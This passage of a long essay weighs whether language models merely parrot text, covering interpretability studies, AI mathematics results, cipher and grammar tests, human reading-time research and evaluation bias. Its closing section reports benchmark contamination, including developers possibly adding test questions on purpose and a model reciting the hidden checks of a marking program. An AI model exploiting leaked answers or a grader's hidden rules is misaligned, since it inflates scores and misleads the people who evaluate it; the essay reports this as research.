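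Another feature responded to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It was active in sums like 36 + 59, but also when the model was completing a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where nothing in the wording looks like a sum. The journal was founded in 1960 and publishes one volume a year, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36). When the researchers replaced this feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed to 1998.

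Lindsey and colleagues also studied how the model writes rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a line ending in "habit". In 25 other poems, they activated either "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the line ended with that word 70% of the time. They found planned words in only about half the poems they examined, perhaps because their tools missed some.

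The rhyme experiment shows that a model can prepare for a later token even though it produces one token at a time. It is weaker evidence about meaning, since rhyme depends on sound. All these findings come from one small commercial model, and the researchers chose the cases because their method worked on them, so the findings show that such mechanisms exist but not how common they are.

### New results in mathematics

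A model that could only recombine known answers should fail on questions nobody has answered. In 2026, AI systems answered many such questions. Williamson lists results from the summer and early autumn, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in algebra and a solution to the forced Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow. In October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus, as OpenAI announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*.

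An algorithm that Anthropic published the same month is especially hard to explain as repetition of the literature. It solves 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of conditions, each about three yes-or-no variables, can all hold at once. Computer scientists had widely assumed that the time needed must grow exponentially with the number of variables, and many published results depended on that assumption. A system that simply followed the prevailing view would have concluded that no method could avoid exponential growth, but Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* reports that a Claude model found the core of such a method without human input.

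Choosing and combining techniques so that every step of a new proof is valid requires sensitivity to what the steps establish, which patterns of wording alone don't supply. A defender of the surface claim could still call these proofs recombination, since they surely use known techniques, but human proofs do too. The results also come from post-trained models, possibly with other software around them, so they are weak evidence of what pretraining achieves by itself.

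Williamson and his collaborators used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, to look for large, regular structures called hypercubes inside a network of permutations. In AlphaEvolve, a language model proposes variations on computer programs and a scoring rule picks out the best. Overnight it found a program that beat all their earlier ones, and the mathematicians then spent several days working out why it succeeded. The model contributed by proposing promising variations, which takes more than copying but doesn't require understanding the final construction.

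Williamson warns that a proof can exist without anyone understanding it. The 1970s proof of the four colour theorem relied on a computer to check a huge number of cases, and the computer understood nothing about maps. So when a language model proves a new theorem, that is excellent evidence that it isn't just recombining known answers, but weaker evidence that it understands in a richer sense.

### The pull of familiar text

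Models can have abstractions and still lean towards familiar wording. *Embers of Autoregression* (2023) predicted this from the models' training in next-token prediction, also called autoregression. It argued that even on a mechanical task with one correct answer, a model should do better when that answer is a likely piece of text.

Shift ciphers are a good test of abstraction. The writer moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "stay" becomes "fgnl". Decoding works the same way whether or not the message makes sense. Yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence and only 13% when it was an unlikely series of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025).

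Bayes' theorem shows how this could happen. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's decoding of the letters favours the correct but odd message over a more natural one by 20 to 1, while its training on ordinary text favours the natural message by 100 to 1. Multiplying the two gives odds of 5 to 1 in favour of the wrong answer. This explanation also implies that GPT-4 was doing some real decoding, because a preference for likely text would never lead it to an unlikely series of words. So the 13% is evidence of abstraction, although the drop from 51% suggests that familiar text easily overrode it.

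Models that reason at length before answering do better, but they are still more accurate when the correct answer is a likely one. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's o1, the first widely known model of this kind. Its accuracy on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It was also much better than earlier models at unusual versions of common tasks. For example, it correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters.

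Near-perfect scores can hide a difference, so McCoy and colleagues made some tasks harder. When all the words in a list began with *i*, o1 sorted them into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It also decoded messages with letters shifted by 13 places, a shift that is common online, more accurately than those shifted by 12, except when the answer was a very likely sentence. o1 is two years old, and its exact scores are a poor guide to those of current models. McCoy and colleagues suggest that letting a model run code could remove the problem, since a program that shifts letters is equally accurate whether or not the message makes sense.

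Bonial and colleagues think this mixture of success and failure calls for a position between "parrot" and "reasoner". In their account, context-directed extrapolation, a model extends patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it uses. This explains how models can learn a new expression from a single definition. For example, models given the definition of "winking at pringles" as indulging in frivolity could interpret new sentences that used it. The account also explains why models do worse when a task departs from its usual form, such as arithmetic in base 9, where 5 + 6 is written 12.

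The account fits much of the evidence, but "extrapolation" is so broad a term that almost any success could count as extending some pattern in trillions of tokens. Bonial and colleagues recognize this danger and say that a model would count against their account if it kept solving new problems when the context ruled out help from its training patterns. The 3-SAT result looks like a possible counterexample, though they limit their claims to text-only models without tools or other added components. Many of the failures they cite come from 2023 and 2024 models.

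### Learning by rote

People can also succeed on familiar problems without grasping the idea behind them. In the early 1990s the Harvard physicist Eric Mazur found that many of his students could follow a procedure to solve exam questions about the currents in a complicated circuit, but could not work out which bulbs in a simple circuit would get brighter when someone closed a switch.

Bonial and colleagues describe such differences with a scale from education research that runs from remembering to understanding to applying. A pupil who has learned about verbs can define them and pick them out in a familiar language, while a linguist can work out which words are verbs in a language nobody has described. Bonial and colleagues place language models at understanding, below the linguist.

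Comparing models with people helps the critic here. We conclude that Mazur's students didn't understand circuits very well, and we don't excuse them because human memory is imperfect. We should be willing to draw the same conclusion about a model that fails whenever a problem looks unfamiliar. But the pattern of failures matters. A student who can only repeat a method will be lost when the question changes, while one who understands it may just make more slips. By that standard, o1 was more like the student who understands, since it could handle second-letter acronyms and usually went wrong only when the task was both unusual and difficult.

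Mazur's students also show why the surface claim can be false even if the reference and intent claims are true. A student with little abstract understanding of electric current still refers to current when she uses the word, and she is still trying to tell the examiner something. A model might instead have the abstraction without reference or intent. For instance, Othello-GPT's internal board would fit any game with the same rules, so its accuracy doesn't show that it is about Othello.

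Kempt and Lavie (2026) argue in *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning!* that the parrot metaphor suited early models but no longer suits models that test and correct their own steps, because a parrot learns nothing from what it has just said. They still think these models lack common sense and grounding in the world. In their view, a process can be good enough to count as reasoning even if it is fundamentally unlike a person's.

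Evidence of abstraction also does little to weaken the claim that language models lack communicative intent. A model that prepares to end a line with "rabbit" is doing a simple kind of planning, which weakens the argument that a program producing one token at a time can't have any aim. But planning a rhyme is not the same as intending to tell a reader something. More abstract representations also don't make anyone accountable for what the model produces.

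## Prediction in people, and the claim that people are parrots too

Another defense of language models is that people are parrots too. Chen and colleagues wrote in their *Nature* commentary that nothing guarantees that human intelligence isn't a sophisticated stochastic parrot, and Sam Altman may have meant the same by "so r u". This argument is about how people produce thoughts and sentences, so it could hold even for someone who never misremembered anything.

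The claim has a weak form, that people predict words among other things, and a strong form, that human thought is only statistical prediction. If the weak form is true, predicting words doesn't prevent a system from understanding them, because people do both. But people might understand because of something else they do that language models don't. We would need the strong form to conclude that prediction is enough for understanding.

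Taken literally, the strong form of the claim implies that nobody has ever meant anything, because Bender and colleagues define a stochastic parrot as something that joins words "without any reference to meaning". Chen and colleagues presumably think that people do mean things, and that sophisticated prediction may be how they do it. But then people aren't stochastic parrots in Bender's sense, and the dispute is about whether prediction can produce meaning.

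### Reading and guessing

Psychologists often measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, the negative logarithm of its probability given the words before it. This is the same quantity as the penalty in pretraining, so after "The capital of Australia is", "Sydney" has a higher surprisal than "Canberra". Surprisal theory holds that words with higher surprisal are harder to process, so people read them more slowly.

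*The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites studies in which surprisal estimates from language models predicted reading times in eleven languages. In six English datasets totalling more than 2.2 million data points, reading time rose linearly with surprisal. Halving a word's probability therefore adds about the same amount of reading time whether the drop is from 50% to 25% or from 2% to 1%. Readers seem sensitive even to differences in probability between words they would hardly ever guess.

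People can also guess a fair number of words when asked. In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) had 50 people guess each of the 5,113 words in a half-hour podcast transcript, in order. They were right 28% of the time on average, while always guessing "the" would have been right 6% of the time. GPT-2 usually gave a high probability to words that people found easy to guess, with a correlation of 0.79. For example, when the narrator described a man throwing down cookies to entice some animals, both people and GPT-2 predicted "monkeys".

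These results support the weak form, but they concern how people read and finish other people's sentences, while the charge of parroting is about how one produces one's own. A woman who tells a friend about her day usually starts from something that happened, and reading times provide little evidence about how she puts it into words.

### Signs of prediction in the brain

Goldstein and colleagues also looked for prediction in people who were only listening. Nine epilepsy patients with electrodes on the surface of their brains heard the same podcast without being asked to guess. The researchers represented each word as a list of numbers that reflected its meaning, and used these numbers to estimate the brain's electrical activity around the time the word was spoken. The estimates were better than chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began.

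The researchers took this as direct evidence that the brain prepares for coming words. They concluded that people and models like GPT-2 both predict the next word, register surprise when the actual word differs from the prediction, and represent words according to context. They added that the internal mechanisms differ.

A later paper, *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* (Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues, 2026), gives a simpler explanation for the early brain signal, which is that neighbouring words carry information about each other. In a detective story, a researcher who knows that the next word is "Holmes" can guess that the listener is now hearing "Sherlock", and can therefore estimate the listener's current brain activity even if the listener's brain predicts nothing.

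To test this explanation, Schönmann and colleagues repeated the analysis with the sound of the speech in place of the brain recordings. A sound can't predict anything, yet the numbers for a coming word still helped to estimate the sound before it, and helped more when the word was predictable. The podcast from the 2022 study showed the same effect. Statistical corrections for the links between neighbouring words did not remove it.

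Schönmann and colleagues accept that people predict words but doubt that this method can show it. *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?* (Antonello, 2026), a commentary on their study, calls for experiments that test causes, since comparisons of this kind show only correlations. The better evidence for prediction comes from what happens after a word arrives, such as slower reading when the word is unexpected. Even that is indirect, because an unexpected word may simply be harder to fit into the sentence.

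Many of these effects are consistent with predictive coding, a theory in which the brain constantly predicts its input and learns from its errors. But in *Evaluating the compatibility of predictive coding as a model of linguistic predictability*, Copeland and Payne (2026) conclude that some effects in reading are hard to reconcile with the theory.

Other researchers have compared the brain with a model's successive layers, each of which transforms the output of the one before. In *Temporal structure of natural language processing in the human brain*, Goldstein, Ham and colleagues (2025) worked out when each of the 48 layers of GPT-2 XL best matched activity in listeners' brains. In Broca's area, a region important for language, deeper layers matched later activity. The correlation between depth and time was 0.85 for words the model had predicted correctly, and Llama 2 showed a similar pattern.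 The pattern was absent in an area close to where the brain first processes sound. People and models may therefore build up their representations of a word in a similar order, though Antonello's caution about correlations applies here too.

### Models that predict too well

If people were just next-word predictors, we might expect better predictors to be better models of people. Until about 2022, they were. Since then, according to Oh and Linzen, models have become better at predicting text and worse at predicting how long people take to read it. For example, after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", a large model assigns a high probability to "Tupelo", but many readers don't know where Elvis was born. The model's low surprisal therefore underestimates how long those readers spend on the word.

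Oh and Linzen cite a study in which models fitted human reading best after training on about two billion tokens, a tiny fraction of what developers use now. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) adds that larger models predict rare words too accurately, because they learn associations that most people never learn. *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports that models that behave much like simple counts of short word sequences fit reading times best.

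Large models may still resemble human readers in their inner layers. Kuribayashi, Oseki and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Like Internally*, calculated what 21 models would have predicted if they had stopped at an earlier layer. Some inner layers of large models fitted human data at least as well as small models did. Early layers tended to match quick measures, such as how long the eyes first rest on a word, and later layers slower ones, such as how long people take to choose between two possible next words. Some of the models had dozens of layers, which gave the researchers many chances to find a good fit.

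Larger models are also better at matching the words people produce when they have to guess, according to *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). One possible reason for the difference is that readers must cope with unexpected words, so very specific predictions may not help them. If so, "prediction" covers at least two things people do, and larger models can be more like people in one and less like them in the other.

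Large models also learn from far more words than a child hears, though a model doesn't need that many to learn grammar. In the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, researchers train models on 100 million words or fewer, and Oh and Linzen report that these models learn robust generalizations about language. Children also learn from more than words, and most learn that bananas are yellow by seeing them.

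None of this refutes the strong form of the claim that people are parrots too. Oh and Linzen attribute much of the mismatch between models and human readers to the models' better memory, so a defender could say that people are also parrots, but remember less and have seen less text.

### Going back to reread

Sentences that mislead the reader, such as "The hiker found the dog was a delightful companion," are a harder problem for the strong form. Most people first think the hiker found a dog, and have to reinterpret the sentence when they reach "was". If prediction explains everything about reading, the surprisal of "was" should account for all the extra difficulty.

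In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested this by tracking the eyes of 368 people. They worked out how surprisal relates to eye movements in ordinary sentences, then used that relationship to predict eye movements in the misleading ones. They tried 409 sets of surprisal estimates, including some from models with human-like memory limits.

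Surprisal largely explained the extra time readers spent on the critical word when their eyes then moved forward, but surprisal from any of the models could not explain the rereading when their eyes moved back. Timkey and colleagues think that in those cases readers had failed to fit the word into the sentence and were working out its structure again.

*An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that surprisal from a suitable model can account for the difficulty of misleading sentences. Surprisal theory therefore remains viable, but probabilities that fit the data are not necessarily the ones people have. The models' success with forward reading also suggests that their predictions were already close to people's, so better estimates alone may not explain the rereading.

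It is hard to say what would count against the strong form if every way of revising an interpretation counts as prediction. A defender could say, for example, that working out the structure again is just more prediction, at the level of the whole sentence. We would then learn little from the theory about how people differ from a program that only estimates the next word.

Language is also only part of human thought. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports that language models are the best available models of the brain's language network, and that the strongest explain nearly all of its response to sentences, after accounting for measurement noise. It adds that "the language network is not the whole mind", since the brain has separate systems for reasoning. Even a perfect match in that network would not explain how people plan a journey or decide whom to trust.

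### A correlation is not a mechanism

Two systems can also make similar predictions in different ways. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, compared three small models with people who had completed 3,085 sentences. The final probabilities of two of the models, GPT-2 and Pythia, had a correlation of 0.92, but the probabilities of people's answers changed sharply at the last layer in GPT-2 and rose gradually in Pythia.

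The researchers also looked at which words each layer favoured. For a sentence about what Easter Island's ecosystem was suffering from, an early layer of GPT-2 favoured common words such as "the" and "a", while an early layer of Pythia favoured strings of brackets and other symbols. If two networks of the same general type can differ this much while giving nearly the same answers, a correlation with human guesses is weak evidence that people work like either of them. The best correlation with people on these sentences was only about 0.45.

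Buxó-Lugo and colleagues add a cautionary example. In the original release of the Natural Stories Corpus, a widely used set of reading times, the times were out of line with the words by one position. Surprisal had still seemed to predict them well. This is less strange than it sounds, because difficulty with one word often slows people down on the next. But it shows that a good fit can survive a mistake about which word people were reading. (Oh and Linzen found that better models fit reading times worse in a second dataset too, so that result doesn't depend on the error.)

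Surprisal therefore helps estimate when reading will be hard, but it doesn't show what readers represent or how they form their expectations. The claim that people are stochastic parrots requires evidence about both.

### What training selects for

A better reply to the parrot charge, which doesn't require people to be parrots, is that a training objective explains how a system came to be as it is but not what it computes. Scott Alexander makes this case in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, by comparing training to evolution. Natural selection shaped the human brain for survival and reproduction, but someone working on a mathematics problem isn't thinking about having children, and a monk can use the same kind of brain to choose celibacy.

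Alexander admits that the analogy is slightly off, because it mixes up two levels. He compares evolution to the companies that design AI systems, and next-token prediction to the way an individual brain learns. He thinks that brains learn largely by predicting their next sensory input. A child learns how tigers behave because that is the best way to predict what a tiger will do, and a model may similarly learn facts about the world because they help it predict text.

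His best example comes from research on how Claude predicts where to break a line of text. The line break is a token, so this is a next-token task. Claude tracks the number of characters in the line so far, represents the count as a position on a spiral in a six-dimensional space, and rotates the spiral to make comparisons. Nobody could have worked out this method from the training objective, and it looks nothing like recalling which token usually follows another.

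The reply refutes the argument that a model can't understand because its training only rewarded prediction, but it doesn't show that models do understand. Evolution also shaped dandelions for reproduction, and they can't do mathematics. Whether a process has produced thought depends on what it built, so evidence from inside models matters more than a description of their training.

Training a model to predict text can leave it with a bias towards familiar text, as GPT-4's difficulty in decoding unlikely messages shows. What a system predicts may also affect what its internal states are about. If a person expects a tiger to stay still and it pounces, the tiger's movement corrects the prediction, whereas in pretraining only the next piece of text corrects the model's prediction. A critic who holds that a model's words don't refer to anything could point to this difference while accepting that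 people and models both learn by prediction.

Alexander is also too confident about people. He treats predictive coding as a key principle of the brain and says that people are predictors on the same levels as AI. Antonello describes predictive coding as one prominent answer to the unsettled question of how the brain learns. The argument about training objectives doesn't depend on predictive coding, because we already know that evolution selected for reproduction and produced people who can think.

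### Bender's refusal

Bender wrote in 2024 that people often ask her, "How do I know that you're not just a stochastic parrot?" She now refuses to talk with anyone who won't "posit my humanity as a basic axiom". She put the same question on a slide in a February 2026 lecture about dehumanisation.

She defines dehumanisation as failing to see another person as fully human, acting on or asserting that view, or being subjected to it. Being fully human, in her sense, means having all human rights, having an inner life and point of view as much as anyone else, and being welcome as one's full self. She objects to comparing brains with computers because it makes people seem simpler, and computers wiser, than they are. She also draws on work that connects the comparison to a long habit of ranking people by how rational they supposedly are.

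Bender's refusal is reasonable as a rule about conversation. Someone who must first prove that she has an inner life isn't taking part as an equal. And no answer she gave could satisfy a questioner who really doubted it, since a parrot might say the same words.

But we can't infer how people produce sentences from an axiom about how to treat them. A neurologist can believe that grief consists of activity in neurons without doubting that a widow is grieving. Likewise, a psychologist could believe that all human thought is prediction and still grant everyone the rights and inner life in Bender's definition. Proposing such a theory need not put anyone's inner life in doubt, although asking a particular woman to prove that she isn't a parrot does.

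Bender could reply that slogans have effects regardless of intent, and that "people are parrots too" encourages companies to treat people as replaceable. That would be a good reason to avoid the slogan, but not evidence about the brain. She doesn't mention an advantage of taking people's humanity as an axiom, which is that respect for them then doesn't depend on whether they are predictors. If it did, a study of eye movements could threaten it.

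In the 2026 lecture, Bender also describes conversation as a joint activity in which people work out each other's intentions. In one example, a man wonders aloud whether to take his umbrella and asks if it is raining. His friend says yes. When he replies that she must think he should take it, she answers that she didn't say that. She has committed to the claim that it is raining but not to any advice, and both of them can keep track of the difference.

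This is a better account of conversation than "people predict words", but it doesn't exclude prediction. The friend's brain might rely on prediction to work out what the man wants. A theory of prediction could at most fully explain how the two people's brains do what they are doing together, which is a separate task from describing what that is.

### Consciousness and moral status

Predicting words exactly as people do would not show that language models are conscious, meaning that they have experiences. In *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, the models that best predict human reading time are close to tables of word counts. If similarity to human prediction were a sign of consciousness, these models would be better candidates than much more capable ones, which hardly anyone would accept.

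Even the strong claim that all human thought is prediction wouldn't settle whether language models are conscious. It would imply that some predicting systems are conscious, since people are. But consciousness might depend on what a system predicts, such as the state of its own body, or on the physical process that makes the predictions. A language model could differ from people in both.

Moral status, which is whether a being's interests matter for its own sake, is even less closely tied to predicting words. A newborn baby can't predict the next word in a sentence, and a stroke can take away much of an adult's language, but we still owe both of them care. Many philosophers think moral status depends on whether a being can suffer or has interests of its own. Reading times and word probabilities don't measure either of these, so differences in how models and people predict words are no evidence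 that models lack them.

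## Double standards, in testing and in use

Applying a double standard means judging two cases differently when there is no relevant difference between them. Someone who says "people misremember too" is often accusing critics of doing this, by forgiving a false statement from a person but treating the same statement from a language model as proof that the model is a parrot.

Whether a difference is relevant depends on what is being judged. A tremor in a surgeon's hands is a good reason not to let her operate, but it isn't evidence about how well she understands anatomy. Similarly, millions of people consulting the same chatbot may be a reason to demand fewer mistakes from it, but it isn't evidence about whether the chatbot understands its answers. A standard can therefore be fair for users deciding how far to rely on a model but unfair for researchers testing what it can do.

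### Performance and competence

*Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2026) starts from the distinction between performance and competence that the linguist Noam Chomsky drew in the 1960s. Performance is how closely a system's behaviour matches the standard for success on a task. Competence is its capacity to meet that standard under fair conditions. A student can perform well without competence by cheating, or fail despite knowing the material because she is nervous.

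When we test people, we accept that a good score can come from tricks and that a bad score can hide a real ability. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers accept only the first for language models and treat a bad score as proof that the ability is missing. They call this anthropocentric bias, which means denying a capacity to a non-human system without good reason because it fails or succeeds differently from people. They suspect it grew out of a sensible wish to avoid seeing human qualities in machines. Their complaint applies more to sceptical academics than to AI companies, which often take good scores at face value.

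One form of the bias is overlooking causes of failure unrelated to the ability being tested. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model is sensitive to English grammar. She could show it "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and ask which is better, or she could measure which sentence the model assigns a higher probability. Jennifer Hu and Michael Frank compared these methods and found that models often did better on the probability measure. Answering a question about grammar takes an extra skill, which a model can lack even if it has learned the grammar.

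Some linguists object to testing models by the probabilities they assign to sentences, because nobody can take that measurement from a person and because a sentence is either grammatical or not, rather than more or less probable. Millière (2024), in *Language Models as Models of Language*, replies that the probabilities still show which features of a sentence a model is sensitive to, and that they predict human judgements well. This is a good reply if we want to know whether a model has learned the grammar, but it is less helpful for comparing how well people and models judge sentences, because they would be taking different tests.

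A model may also fail because it can't do enough computation before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf compare this to making a student do a calculation in her head that she could have done on paper. They tried an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations before answering. It had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and needed larger jars. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", but after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

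Interference inside a model can also hide an ability. Small networks that learn a simple kind of arithmetic sometimes develop a general method while they still hold memorized answers from earlier in training. These answers interfere with the method until further training removes them. Millière and Rathkopf point out that researchers can isolate the general method and show that it works, even when the network's ability appears fragile.

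A defender of the models could abuse this idea by finding an excuse for every failure. Millière and Rathkopf's discussion of the grammar test suggests two conditions that make this harder. The supposed cause of a failure must really lower the score, and it must be separate from the ability the test is meant to measure.

It isn't always clear whether an excuse meets these conditions. Models have matched average people on letter puzzles such as "If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become?", but they did worse when researchers shuffled the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence that the models lacked a general ability to reason by analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled puzzles require counting positions in the new alphabet, which models do badly without extra software. Counting may be separate from analogy, but keeping track of an unfamiliar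 order seems close to what the shuffled puzzles test, so this excuse is weaker than the one about grammar questions.

People may also deny a model credit for succeeding because it did not use the human method, which Millière and Rathkopf call "mechanistic chauvinism". A model that learns a general procedure for addition different from ours can still add. They say in a preprint that a giant table of memorized sums would not be competent, because it could not handle new ones. The lookup table in Maudlin's reply to Chen and colleagues is therefore a reason to check how general a method is, not to reject every method that people don't use.

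People are the only undisputed example of thinking with language, and models learn from human writing, so we might still think people are the right yardstick. Millière and Rathkopf agree that research has to start with human abilities, but they treat these as a guide to what to look for, not a list of requirements. If we defined understanding as something only neurons can produce, no experiment could show that a model had it.

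These arguments bear mostly on the surface claim, which is about what models have learned. They have less force against the reference and intent claims, which don't depend on how well a model performs.

### A grammar test that people seemed to win

In "The keys that the man near the cabinet holds are red", the verb "are" goes with "keys", while "holds" goes with "man". One subject-verb pair is nested inside another, so a reader has to track two subjects at once. Many linguists regard the ability to handle such nesting as a hallmark of human language.

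Yair Lakretz and colleagues tested a network and people on Italian sentences of this kind in *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020). The network was an LSTM, an older design than the transformer. Only a few of its 1,300 units tracked whether a distant subject was singular or plural. The researchers reasoned that such a small mechanism could follow one distant subject but not two, and predicted that the network would get the inner verb wrong. As predicted, the network failed on that verb, performing worse than chance.

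Sixty-one Italian students then read similar sentences, one word every half second, and reported any mistakes they noticed. They also had trouble with the inner verb but did better than chance.

Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues then tested transformers in *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans* (2021). They gave English sentences to four versions of GPT-2 and compared the probabilities of the singular and plural verbs. The models almost never got the inner verb wrong in short sentences such as "The keys that the man holds are red". When the researchers added three words, as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", the models chose "hold" more often than "holds". This happened only when the inner subject was singular and the nouns on either side of it were plural.

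A system that only tracked which words tend to appear close together might well make this mistake, since the plural "cabinets" comes just before the verb, so the result looked like good evidence for the surface claim. The paper's title says that people are different, but the people it refers to were the Italian students from the earlier experiment.

The students also had much more help than GPT-2. They knew what kinds of mistakes to look for, each of their two sessions began with 40 practice sentences, and they found out after every answer whether they were right. GPT-2 received each sentence with no indication that it was part of a grammar test.

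Andrew Lampinen repeated the test with Chinchilla, a larger transformer, and put several example sentences before each question. According to Millière, it did better than people even on the hardest sentences. Millière and Rathkopf add that models matched or beat people on sentences with deeper nesting than the students had faced. Lampinen also reanalysed the students' answers and found that, even after practice, the students were close to chance the first few times they met the difficult structures.

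Chinchilla was larger and newer than GPT-2, so the examples may not explain all of the improvement. But size alone was not enough, because GPT-3, which was larger than Chinchilla, did no better than chance on the same kind of sentence in a standard set of tests.

The students could have learned a shortcut, such as matching the inner verb to the second noun, from their 80 practice sentences with feedback. A critic who disqualifies Chinchilla because the examples taught it the answer, perhaps by revealing the same shortcut, would therefore have to disqualify the students too.

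The comparison still isn't perfectly even, because each word disappeared from the students' screen after a quarter of a second, while a transformer has the whole sentence in its context. Lampinen's result is therefore weak evidence that models are better than people at grammar, but much stronger evidence that the earlier experiments had not found a limit that people can overcome and transformers can't.

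### An idealized human

A test can also be unfair because researchers overestimate people. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this mistake "anthropofabulation" and finds examples of it in animal research. Some experimenters compared children sitting on a familiar adult's lap with chimpanzees facing a human stranger through a plastic screen. They could overlook the difference because they assumed human abilities don't depend on such comforts.

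Buckner thinks critics of neural networks make a similar mistake when they say that people can learn from a single example while networks need thousands. A baby who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles. People need to see at least ten to twelve images a second to perceive smooth motion, and at that rate ten minutes would provide 6,000 to 7,200 views. The brain also replays experiences during sleep and daydreaming. Buckner concludes that ten minutes of play might count as tens of thousands of examples.

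This argument is a weaker defense of language models than of the image and game-playing systems that Buckner discusses, and he deliberately leaves language out. A 12-year-old would need to have replayed every word about 150,000 times to match the amount of text that Llama 3 trained on.

Buckner also warns against demands for "real" or "genuine" learning when critics can change what those words require. One group of critics reserved "real" learning for people who could use formal definitions to justify what they had learned. By that standard, children don't really learn to walk or talk. The warning also applies to anyone who says a model lacks "real understanding" without explaining what would count as having it. It doesn't apply to Bender and Koller, who give a definition that others can dispute.

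Psychologists designed many famous memory experiments to produce errors, and we can also underestimate people if we forget this. Someone who excuses a chatbot's invented references by citing word-list experiments is comparing the chatbot with people in conditions chosen to make them misremember. Buckner's remedy, accurate evidence about people, can therefore count against the models as well as for them.

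### Crediting models too easily

In the early 1900s a horse called Clever Hans seemed to solve arithmetic problems by tapping a hoof, but he was responding to cues that his owner gave without realising it. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, by Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, discusses this alongside a case in which researchers underestimated an animal. Early researchers concluded that dogs couldn't keep track of hidden objects, but the dogs had been paying attention to the container that carried the reward instead of the reward. Later tests suggested that dogs can keep track of hidden objects.

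Language makes it especially easy to give a machine too much credit. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) use the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind text because the text resembles human writing, much as we see faces in clouds. They think this can happen even when people know they are talking to a program. This is close to Bender and colleagues' point that readers supply the coherence they find. Fluent text alone is poor evidence of a mind, though some of these impressions could still be right, as Freire and colleagues acknowledge.

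Test scores can mislead in a similar way if the questions and answers were in the training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) describes several ways this can happen. Developers may collect the test files from the web by accident, or collect blog posts that discuss the solutions. They may also include test questions on purpose to get a higher score.

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) reports some unusually clear cases from November. The researchers gave four base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let them keep writing after they had answered. Some then produced other questions from the same test, along with the correct answers, none of which were in the prompt. One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced the misspelling "examble" from a programming test.

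The researchers then recalculated the models' scores, counting every leaked question as wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 tests fell from 85.17 to 68.55, which moved it from first place to last. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. These are some of ERNIE's results, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Test | Questions leaked | Original score | Score with leaked questions marked wrong | Accuracy on the other questions |
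|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.66% | about 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.21% | 17.21% | about 86% |

If ERNIE had succeeded only by reciting leaked answers, it should have done badly on the questions it didn't recite, but the last column shows that it did almost as well on those. It may have been able to solve most of the questions without the leaked answers. It may also have seen the remaining questions in training without reproducing them closely enough to meet the researchers' strict test. The adjusted score can't be used to distinguish between these explanations, because it is calculated as if the model would have failed every leaked question.

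New questions are a better check. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* also describes a test in which researchers changed the requirements or starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's success rate fell from 83.8% to 68%. Some of the drop may be because the altered tasks were harder, but it suggests that familiarity had helped. Still, a model that had only memorized the old solutions would not have solved two-thirds of the altered tasks.

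The same model's output seemed to reflect the hidden rules of another test. When researchers gave it a task about writing four-part harmony and prompted it to list the instructions, it gave the exact vocal ranges that the marking program checked, even though the instructions had not mentioned any ranges.

Contamination may matter less for comparing models with each other. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 models' scores on original and reworded questions, and found that contamination mostly raised all the models' scores without changing their order. But that doesn't help when comparing models with people. If every model gains five points from questions it has seen, they all move up relative to people who were seeing the questions for the first time.

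*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), a sceptical work, cites a review of 55 studies that found no consistently reliable way to detect contamination. It concludes that contamination can rarely be ruled out, and that this weakens the inference from a high score to an ability. The conclusion is reasonable for a public test with fixed questions, but contamination is much less of a problem for a proof of a theorem that nobody had proved before.

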